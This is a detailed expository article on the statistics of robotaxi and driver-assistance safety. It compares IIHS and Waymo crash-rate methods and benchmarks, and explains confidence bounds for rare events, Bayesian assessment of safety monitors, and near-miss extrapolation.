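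Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written version of the same test to similar records. Among crashes selected the way IIHS had selected them, the model classed 26.8% as at least possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the earlier reading. If Waymo's count of driverless crashes rose in proportion, it would be 79 instead of 64, and the ratio to human drivers would be 0.39.

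Jang's figure is probably also too low, because companies' descriptions often omit facts they enter elsewhere in the same report. For 7.5% of injury crashes and 17.9% of crashes with an airbag deployment, the model returned "no" because the text never mentioned the injury or the airbag. The omitted airbag deployments don't affect the IIHS count, because Teoh and colleagues treated every recorded deployment as reportable.

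A mechanical test would avoid these judgements, but it can fail in other ways. Counting every crash that ends in a tow as serious can overstate severity for driverless cars, because fleets send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even when a light knock has only disturbed a sensor. In Jang's data, 791 crashes ended with a tow for the automated car alone and 159 with a tow for the other vehicle. With all tows included, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

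### Miles, benchmark and interval

The next step is to measure exposure, the number of miles driven. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash count in Los Angeles tripled while its rate per mile fell. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, but no national rule requires this, and other companies release little or nothing. The IIHS files contain 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise cars, yet Teoh and colleagues could not compute a rate for Cruise. Waymo's rate also depends on the company's own mileage figure. If that figure were 5% too high, the crash rate would be about 5% too low.

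Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crashes instead. Every rear-end crash between two vehicles has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck is exactly 1 for human drivers as a group. For driverless cars it was 0.12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The method uses how often vehicles are struck as a measure of how much they are on the road, so if driverless cars are hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look safer than they are. The IIHS counts for Waymo are similar, at 2 striking and 13 struck, but neither result measures how often the cars crash.

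Teoh and colleagues based their benchmark on all human driving in the four urban areas except on freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver. This driving totaled 222 billion miles and involved about 900,000 crash involvements. Each vehicle in a crash counts as one involvement, so a collision between two cars counts as two.

Crashes per mile and crashed vehicles per mile are easy to confuse. According to Waymo, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9 instead, a fleet that drove exactly like the public would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

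*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used a different benchmark, Uber drivers in San Francisco, whose work is closer to a robotaxi's. Waymo says that no public source gives the mileage of such drivers and their crashes across a wide range of outcomes.

Drivers of new cars are a stricter benchmark than drivers in general, because their cars have modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for the whole driving population and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so better equipment explains little of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, and the study had not been peer reviewed when Waymo described it.

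The interval is simple to compute. If a and b are the two crash counts, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of their rates runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where:

k = e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With 64 Waymo crashes and about 900,000 human ones, k is 1.28. The ratio of 0.32 therefore has an interval of 0.25 to 0.40, as Teoh and colleagues report. The human count hardly matters, since 1/900,000 is tiny. The same formula gives these intervals for the cities:

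| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.64) |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.26 to 4.1) |

Austin's figure is based on two crashes and is consistent with anything from a quarter of the human rate to four times it. San Francisco's is harder to interpret. Injury crashes make up 53% of reported human crashes there, against 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes are missing from police records. Waymo (2025) mentions this weakness in California's data in its release notes. Underreporting lowers the measured human crash rate, so Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is probably larger than 35%. For injury crashes alone, the advantage was about 75%,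 but that figure is based on five crashes.

In Phoenix the bias may be in the opposite direction. Arizona's threshold for a police report was $300 of damage, so the count includes more minor human crashes.

The interval of 0.25 to 0.40 accounts only for chance. Counting all crashes instead of only the "yes" cases changes the ratio from 0.12 to 1.8, which is far outside that interval.

### Why Waymo's rates are twice as high

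Waymo's own comparison is much larger. Its latest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. Besides the reductions given earlier (95% for serious injuries and 82% for any injury), it reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. The injury result agrees well with the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found. But the rates behind the two percentages are very different, as these figures for injury crashes per million miles show:

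| Area | Waymo's cars, IIHS count | Waymo's cars, Waymo's count | Human drivers, IIHS | Human drivers, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Austin | 0 | 0.52 | 1.42 | 3.25 |
| All areas | 0.28 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 3.77 |

(Waymo's total also includes Atlanta.)

The different periods don't explain the gap. An earlier release from Waymo gave even higher rates, 0.74 for its cars and 3.97 for human drivers.

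For Waymo's cars, most of the difference probably comes from the definition of an injury crash. Waymo counts any alleged injury. It includes a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike and the empty bike slid into a Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues counted an injury crash only if it was also possibly reportable, and they judged that someone who complained of pain but left the scene would probably not have called the police. They also kept crashes with injuries of unknown severity in a separate group.

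Their 736 incidents across all companies include 75 with a known injury and 20 of unknown severity. Only 41 of the 75 passed the reportability test. Counting all 95 instead of 41 would make the total 2.3 times as large. This is close to the difference in the table, where Waymo's rates are about 2.2 times the IIHS rates in each of the three largest cities.

Teoh and colleagues left the police count of human drivers' crashes unchanged and removed minor crashes from Waymo's count. Waymo instead kept its own minor injuries and increased the human count to allow for unreported crashes. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the police figure is 68% of the true one, so Waymo divides it by 0.68. In Phoenix, this raises the IIHS figure from 1.33 to 1.96, close to Waymo's benchmark. In Los Angeles, it gives 2.54, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 2.49.

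The same correction raises San Francisco's figure only from 1.27 to 1.87, far short of 6.71. The choice of area and streets matters more here. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, because federal mileage is reported that way. Waymo uses data for the counties where it operates and weights each area of about half a square mile by how much its cars drive there.

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 60% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 4.4, the average human drivers would have with that mix of driving. When Waymo introduced this weighting in October 2024, the change raised the overall injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84.

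The principle is sound, since a taxi fleet that works downtown should be compared with other traffic downtown. But the result depends on estimates of human mileage in very small areas. If the estimate for a busy district is too low, the human crash rate there comes out too high. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash counts for each area, so others can check them.

San Francisco has a large influence on the overall result. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that its benchmark predicts. Rough calculations from the published rates show how far the 82% would fall under other assumptions:

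| Change to Waymo's benchmark | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| San Francisco's rate from the whole urban area | 71% |
| Both | 57% |

The last row's comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo. It counts every injury alleged against a Waymo car but only police-reported crashes for human drivers, and it compares downtown taxis with drivers across the Bay Area. Waymo's rate is still much lower.

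The close agreement between 81% and 82% is partly a coincidence, because differences at the city level largely cancel out in the total. The IIHS rates imply reductions of 81% in Phoenix, 77% in Los Angeles and 76% in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 71%, 65% and 90%. The IIHS figures for single cities rest on seven injury crashes or fewer, so a range of 65% to 90%, depending on the city, summarizes the results better than a single figure of about 80%.

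The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain. It comes from national data, and Waymo acknowledges that local reporting may differ. For crashes with only property damage, the company's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The first figure would multiply the human crash count by 2.5 and the second by 3.3.

Airbag deployments avoid some of these problems, because they are easy to identify and Waymo applies no such correction to them. Serious injuries matter more but are much rarer. The published percentages imply about 3 serious crashes for Waymo, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 90%.

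Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, and Waymo (2026) presents this in its publicity as at least 841 people who avoided injuries. This is plausible because an injury crash hurts at least one person, but it goes beyond the data. The federal files give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, and Waymo states on its methods page that a rate per injured person therefore cannot be computed.

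Both groups draw on the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which lists the main difficulties in comparing crash rates and ways to deal with them. Members of both the IIHS and Waymo teams helped write it, and Waymo says work is under way to make it an international standard. One of its main recommendations is to find ways to reconcile different reporting rules. It also supports cautious choices where data are unclear, which is why Teoh and colleagues counted "maybe" as "yes". The checklist makes such choices visible but leaves them to the analyst, and the Teoh and Waymo studies show that two careful teams can follow it and still get absolute rates that differ by more than a factor of two.

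### Empty cars, old software and crimes without a crash

Robotaxis often have no occupants who could be injured in a crash. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone in the Waymo. Among more serious crashes, Jang found that 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars.

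The effect on the crash rate is smaller. If the 31 empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the IIHS sample would contain about 29 crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome, instead of 21. Waymo's advantage on that measure would fall from 75% to 66%. This adjustment is rough because cars with passengers may drive at different times and on different roads.

Waymo replies that its count includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The similar reduction in airbag deployments suggests that empty seats are not the main explanation. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people exposed to a crash is a real benefit, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

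An overall rate also combines different kinds of crash. In Waymo's data, injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes between vehicles are only 48% below it, with 88 crashes where the benchmark predicts 169. Robotaxis can do much less to prevent another driver from hitting them from behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 91% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead and 40% fewer in which another vehicle hit them, though the uncertainty interval for the 40% figure includes zero.

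Both studies also pool data from different software versions. If a faulty version drove 5% of the miles and crashed three times as often as the rest, the overall rate would rise by only 10%. Waymo argues that recent miles dominate its total and that splitting the data leaves too few crashes to compare. It adds that researchers routinely pool products from several manufacturers when studying technologies such as automatic braking.

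That argument has weakened as the fleet has grown. Waymo's total mileage rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026, according to an earlier Waymo release, to 271.3 million at the end of June. That one quarter added about as many miles as the entire IIHS study covered. At Waymo's average rate, that many miles would produce about 34 injury crashes, enough to detect a large change in the crash rate but not a small one. There would still be far too few serious crashes to judge a software release.

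The most important omission from crash counts is dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash, as with the closed freeway lanes. In another case, mentioned in *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a federal regulator disclosed in December 2025 that Waymo was recalling software that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. American drivers must stop for such buses because children may be crossing the road.

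The right measure of exposure for illegally passing stopped buses is the number of stopped buses a fleet encounters. Suppose a fleet encounters 2,000 in 200 million miles and illegally passes 20. That is one in every hundred encounters, though the rate seems negligible when expressed as 0.1 violations per million miles. Neither federal crash reports nor mileage totals include the number of encounters.

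### The June 2025 break in the federal data

On 16 June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report every minor crash. They now have to report a crash without injuries only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, involves only one vehicle, or involves the automated vehicle striking another vehicle or an object. Teoh and colleagues welcome the threshold because it is closer to the rules for human drivers and gives researchers fewer reports to read.

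The new rule treats similar crashes differently. Suppose a fleet has 100 minor collisions with other vehicles a year, each causing less than $1,000 of damage. The fleet's cars strike the other vehicle in 20 of these and are struck in the other 80. Under the old rule, the company reports all 100. Under the new rule, it reports only the 20 in which its car struck the other vehicle. With no change in anyone's driving, the reported count falls by 80%, and the share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi did the striking rises from 20% to 100%.

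Waymo therefore stopped comparing its total crash rate with a human benchmark, since no human data follow such a rule. It already considered this comparison its least trustworthy. Both versions require reports of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, so those series can continue.

The break affects any count that mixes minor and serious crashes, perhaps including the fall in American incidents per mile between 2024 and 2025 described earlier. Most of those incidents involved only property damage, and the rule changed halfway through 2025. If the counts come from the federal files, some of the apparent improvement may be due to the new threshold. An analyst could reduce the problem by applying the new rule to the older reports, but these often describe damage too vaguely, using terms like "minor damage" that could mean $200 or $2,000.

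The new form also dropped the question of whether police were investigating, which was one of the signs that Teoh and colleagues used to check their coding. They think the coding is unsustainable anyway, because three people can't keep reading every report as fleets grow. They ask NHTSA to identify one main record per crash, adopt the injury scale that police use and require companies to report mileage by month and place. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president also says that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

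### Disengagements and Tesla's figures

Disengagement rates are hard to compare when companies differ in which driver takeovers they count. Test drivers take over for many reasons, from avoiding an imminent collision to letting someone merge. Suppose two companies each run the same software for 100,000 miles and record 200 takeovers. One reports all 200. The other replays each case in simulation and reports only the 10 in which the car would have hit something. The second company's published rate is a twentieth of the first's, even though the cars drove the same way.

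The exposure is misleading too, because once a car can handle a district without a driver, the test record no longer includes its miles there. The record is left with driving in new cities, bad weather and other situations that the software has yet to master. Improvements to a company's cars can therefore raise its disengagement rate. Waymo and Cruise publicly objected to the measure in 2020 as a poor way to judge or compare driverless cars. The objection is correct, though both companies had an interest in making it. The counts are still useful inside a company that applies one definition to a fixed set of routes.

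For years, Tesla's safety reports compared miles per crash for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, with a national average. The main difficulty with this comparison is exposure, because people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, while the national average covered a wider mix of roads. Tesla also counted only crashes in which an airbag or another restraint deployed, whereas the national figure included all crashes that police had recorded, many of them milder.

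A difference in the mix of roads can by itself make a system look safer than human drivers. Suppose people have 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 2 on other roads, and do 30% of their driving on freeways. Their average is 1.55 per million miles, or one crash every 645,000 miles. A system with the same crash rate on each type of road, but which did 90% of its driving on freeways, would average 0.65, or one crash every 1.5 million miles, and would seem 2.4 times as safe.

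A human supervises Tesla's system and can take over before a crash, so its crash figure describes the human and the system together and can't be compared with a driverless car's. Drivers may also switch the system off when conditions get difficult, so the riskiest miles are counted as manual driving. Tesla partly addresses this by counting any crash within five seconds of the system being switched off, and its later figures separate highways from other roads. Those changes help, but if a driver takes over a minute before reaching heavy traffic, the system's record still excludes the miles driven in that traffic.

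Miles per crash is also an awkward unit because equal differences in it can represent different reductions in crash rate. In an example Waymo quotes from the RAVE checklist, one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

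The accident rate for Tesla's robotaxis would need a separate calculation, with driverless miles as the denominator. IIHS reported in July 2026 that Waymo was the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage.

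## Estimating rare accidents from short records and near misses

Waymo's cars have had enough injury crashes to give a fairly stable rate. Deaths are far rarer, so even a large fleet may have only a few on record, or none. Analysts can estimate such risks either by calculating the highest rate consistent with a very small count or by extrapolating from near misses, which happen much more often.

### What a clean record proves

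A system with no accidents on record can still have a substantial accident rate. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in T miles is:

P(no accidents) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so:

upper limit = 3 / T

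A drone that has flown 1,000 hours without a crash could still have a true rate of up to 3 crashes per 1,000 hours.

Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes accepts for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%.

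These distances are minimums because they assume that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to observe. If a car's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the same approach implies that it would have to drive about 5 billion miles before the upper confidence limit on its rate would be likely to fall below the human rate.

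Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. That still holds, but fleets after release have grown enormously. When they wrote, Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles were just short of the required distance. In March, Waymo (2026) was adding more than 4 million a week, so it probably passed 275 million in the first days of July. (Using the 2015 death rate of 1.12, which appears in later testimony from RAND, the requirement would be 267 million, and Waymo had already passed it.)

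However, the 275 million miles count as proof only if they include no deaths. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately, but they are part of its total of about three serious crashes, so at most about three of its confirmed cases were fatal. Each fatal crash raises the requirement:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles | Miles needed for a limit of 1.09 |
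|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

The count also depends on which deaths an analyst includes. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports an August crash in Dallas in which, according to police, a car hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count of all fatal crashes would include this one, but a count of only those the robotaxi caused might not. The human figure of 1.09 includes every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include such cases. That figure is still a rough benchmark for robotaxis, because it covers rural roads, freeways and motorcycles and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved.

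The rule of 3 also helps check claims about single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, which puts the upper limit on its serious crash rate at 0.045 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.15, so the true reduction is probably at least 70%. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, and the upper limit of 0.35 is above the benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers would average about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by luck.

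### An interval for three events

For the three or so serious crashes in all cities together, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 expected events. The lower limit is the average at which three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which three or fewer would. The simpler formula of the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root gives −0.4 to 6.4, which includes impossible negative values. Kalra and Paddock use this formula only for counts above about 30.

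Over 271.3 million miles, the exact interval equals 0.2 to 3.2 serious crashes per 100 million miles. Against the benchmark's 58 crashes, Waymo's 95% reduction has an interval of about 85% to 99%, if the benchmark is right. Three serious crashes are enough for a strong conclusion because the benchmark is so much higher. The same mileage is too small to show much about deaths, because only about three would be expected at the national rate.

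### Conservative Bayesian inference

The upper limits above depend only on the record. An assessor usually knows more, such as how the developer tested the software and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor first expresses it as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and then updates the prior with the record.

When there are few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior. Two assessors could agree that a car is probably safe, choose prior distributions of slightly different shape, and reach very different conclusions from the same driving record. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the extra assumptions needed to specify a full prior can make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

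Conservative Bayesian inference avoids those extra assumptions. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate meets the design target." Many priors fit that statement. The method searches all of them for the one that gives the lowest final confidence, and reports that figure. In the simplest case the result is:

confidence = a·L₁ / (a·L₁ + (1 − a)·L₂)

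The number a is the prior confidence that the system meets its target. L₁ is the lowest probability of the observed record among all failure rates that meet the target, and L₂ is the highest among all rates too high for the claim. The formula thus interprets the record in the way least favorable to the system.

As an example, take the claim that a car's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, and a design target of a tenth of that. The number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence depends on the starting point:

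| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the testing to a feasible amount if prior confidence is high. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs slightly more than the 275 million miles that the simple rule requires. The method therefore relies on existing confidence and doesn't create evidence. In the first row, 90 of the 95 percentage points come from the prior, so a regulator should examine the reasons for that 90% at least as closely as the mileage.

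### Logs that omit the type of failure

A cautious method can still give an over-optimistic answer if the record leaves out relevant details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies this problem for a safety monitor, a program that checks each plan from the main driving software and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening on a safe plan (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous one (a false negative).

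Their model treats each decision as an independent trial with three possible outcomes. The monitor raises a false alarm with probability p, misses a hazard with probability q and is otherwise correct. For n decisions with k₁ false alarms and k₂ misses, the probability of the record is proportional to:

p^k₁ × q^k₂ × (1 − p − q)^(n − k₁ − k₂)

If the log gives only the total number of failures, k, this becomes:

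(p + q)^k × (1 − p − q)^(n − k)

If the monitor allows a plan, analysts can often determine the outcome by checking what happened next. If it makes the car brake, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, because a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad assume these reconstructions are reliable enough and do not model errors in them.

The example data are a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, all made by one software version at signalised intersections in dry daytime conditions, at speeds of 10 to 15 m/s. The monitor raises two false alarms, misses two hazards and is correct on the other 49,996 decisions.

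Applying their formulas to this log shows why the type of failure matters. The calculation uses made-up prior beliefs. The assessor is 90% confident that the total failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and certain that no such monitor has a rate below 5 in a million for either type of failure. The claim is that the total rate is at most 3 in 10,000.

| What the log shows | Lowest justified confidence in the claim |
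|---|---|
| Four failures of unknown type | 96% |
| Two of each type | 96% |
| Three of one type and one of the other | 73% |
| Four of one type | 2% |

Confidence is so low in the last row because the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that almost never misses a hazard and whose few failures are nearly all false alarms. Such a monitor would be very unlikely to miss four hazards, so four misses are strong evidence that this one is bad. If the log records only "four failures", they could all be false alarms, which a good monitor would sometimes produce, so confidence stays high even though the assessor has less information.

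The effect is even stronger if the assessor sets a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type of failure. A good monitor might then never miss a hazard, and a single miss would permanently reduce confidence to zero. With an untyped log, confidence would recover after enough correct decisions.

Salako and Muhammad also calculate how long recovery takes after one failure, using a much stricter target of about 1 failure in 10 billion decisions. Failure type makes no difference until a failure occurs. If the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before the failure, the untyped analysis then requires roughly 10 billion more, while the typed analysis, with a minimum rate for each type, requires about 10 trillion. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second around the clock, would need eight years to make 10 trillion decisions. These targets are illustrative,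 and nobody has converted them into injuries per mile.

A critic could call the least favourable prior absurd because it changes with the data and no assessor would hold it in advance. Salako and Muhammad accept that nobody has to believe it, but reasonably reply that the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule it out. This suggests using the method to find out what evidence is missing. An assessor who gets 2% should look for data on how often comparable monitors miss hazards. If the types of failure are unknown, it is safest to calculate the result for every possible split of the failures and report the lowest. For the 50,000 decisions above, that would be 2% instead of 96%.

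### Dependent events and changing software

All these calculations assume that events are independent. If failures come in bursts, the upper limit for a clean record is higher. For example, if cars that share software tend to fail in groups of four, the rule of 3 applies to groups, so the upper limit is 3 groups, or 12 failures, per T miles. A fleet would then need four times as many failure-free miles to establish the same upper limit as with independent failures.

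Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address this by adding another unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. An assessor therefore needs the order of the failures as well as their number. Salako and Muhammad tested a similar model on records with no failures. When the assessor had some doubt that runs were independent, the lowest justified confidence first rose with the length of the record but eventually fell towards zero. A very long record without failures could mean that the system stayed in easy conditions throughout. More miles in the same conditions cannot settle that doubt, so the assessor needs records from different ones.

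Software updates limit the evidence further. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates or changes in the operating environment. If the count restarts after every update, it becomes nearly impossible to prove a claim about the death rate. Suppose a single version had driven all of Waymo's roughly 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 without a death. The upper limit on its death rate would still be 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Those miles would raise the 90% prior confidence used above to only 94%.

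Assessors can instead carry over some evidence from the old version, if they can justify a stated level of confidence that the new version is no worse. Reliability growth models also use evidence from earlier versions, by fitting a trend to past failures and projecting it forward. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes their use with disengagements, which are a doubtful measure for the reasons given earlier. Both methods depend on updates usually being improvements, so they are least reliable when an update introduces a new fault.

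### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses provide evidence faster than crashes do, because a junction with one crash a year may have several near misses a day. Researchers can estimate the crash rate from these near misses using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a few decades of river levels. According to *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, Songchitruksa and Tarko were the first to apply it to crashes in this way.

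The block maxima method divides the record into equal periods and keeps only the worst event in each. If one period contains three dangerous events, the method discards two of them. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every event beyond a chosen threshold. For road traffic, analysts often use negative time to collision, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash is at zero. A threshold of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5, and an encounter with a time to collision of 0.9 seconds becomes −0.9, which exceeds the threshold by 0.6 seconds.

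If the threshold is high enough, the sizes of these exceedances approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that an exceedance is larger than y is:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an exceedance, and the shape ξ determines how quickly very large ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, an exceedance can be no larger than σ/|ξ|.

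A crash is an exceedance of at least 1.5 seconds. With a scale of 0.3, three shape values give very different predictions:

| Shape ξ | Probability that an exceedance is a crash | Crashes in 2,000 exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0067 | 13.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.00098 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the maximum exceedance is exactly 1.5 seconds, so the model treats crashes as impossible.

The data may not be enough to tell which row is right. Under the three shapes, about 14, 11 and 8 out of 100 exceedances would have a time to collision below 0.9 seconds, and chance could easily produce differences that small. The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances, so with 100 exceedances and a true shape of −0.1, the 95% interval is about −0.28 to 0.08, which covers all three rows. Narrowing it to ±0.05 takes about 1,200 exceedances.

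The choice of threshold adds more uncertainty. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary traffic, which follows a different distribution, and one that is too high leaves too few events. Analysts usually plot the average exceedance against the threshold and look for the point where the curve becomes straight, as the theory predicts, but careful analysts can choose different points.

### Predictions compared with recorded crashes

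In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared such predictions with police records from five signalised junctions in Leeds. They took near misses from simulated traffic, in which a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries drove the vehicles. For each junction, they simulated one hour of morning traffic five times, fitted the distribution to the near misses and predicted the number of crashes per year.

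A prediction counted as successful if it fell within the 95% interval for the recorded crash rate. Analysing the five runs separately and averaging the results gave successful predictions at all five junctions, while pooling the runs before fitting did so at only three. At the junction with the most crashes, 2.67 a year, averaging predicted 4.25 and pooling predicted 2.11. At another, with one crash a year, the predictions were 1.79 and 0.01, respectively.

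This is weak evidence for the method, because the test is easy to pass. The five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide. For a junction with one crash a year, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92. Guessing 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five, with an average error of 0.65 crashes a year, compared with 0.61 for the better-scoring method.

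The calculation also appears to have an error. The fitted distribution gives the probability that one exceedance is a crash, so the expected number of crashes depends on how many exceedances occur. The paper's formula leaves out that number and multiplies the probability only by the number of observation periods in a year. The published predictions roughly match its results. The omission also helps to explain why pooling changed the results so much. Pooling five one-hour runs leaves the probability per exceedance about the same, but the formula then divides by five hours instead of one. A corrected calculation would predict considerably more crashes, and it is unclear how many junctions would still pass.

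The annual figure also comes from treating all 8,760 hours of the year like the morning peak, which probably raises the predictions. The two problems may partly cancel out, but a match produced by offsetting errors would not carry over to other junctions.

Liu and colleagues mention earlier studies that made successful predictions with simpler simulated drivers. All of them first tuned the drivers to recorded traffic from the same junctions. Near-miss methods may therefore work best where analysts already have detailed local data, and less well for a new road or a new kind of vehicle.

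### Whether human near-miss relations hold for machines

Even a well-tested relation between human near misses and human crashes might not apply to driverless cars. TRL, the British research organisation, expects the link between human drivers' infractions and their crashes to hold for automated vehicles too, especially for infractions involving right of way. But Simpson, a safety researcher at TRL, warns that some leading measures may apply differently to machines and that there are too few data to establish the links.

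The physical argument supports the optimistic view. Any vehicle has to come close to another road user before hitting one, and a pedestrian's injuries depend on the impact speed, whether a person or software was driving. Humans also still drive most of the vehicles around a robotaxi, so many of its near misses begin with the kinds of human error that existing research covers.

Peaks-over-threshold does not need any data from human drivers, because an analyst can fit the distribution to the robotaxi's own near misses. This avoids borrowing a ratio from human drivers, but it still assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses.

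That assumption can fail in either direction. A car closing on an obstacle at 10 m/s from 10 metres away has a time to collision of 1 second. A driver who needs a second to react will hit it. Software that reacts in a tenth of a second has 9 metres left and can stop with 5.6 m/s² of braking, so the same near miss is much less dangerous for the software. But if the software has not detected the obstacle, the car will not brake at all. A fleet with that fault could have few near misses on record before a serious crash. Human drivers also fail to brake when they fall asleep, but the resulting crashes are already in the human crash records that researchers use to check their predictions.

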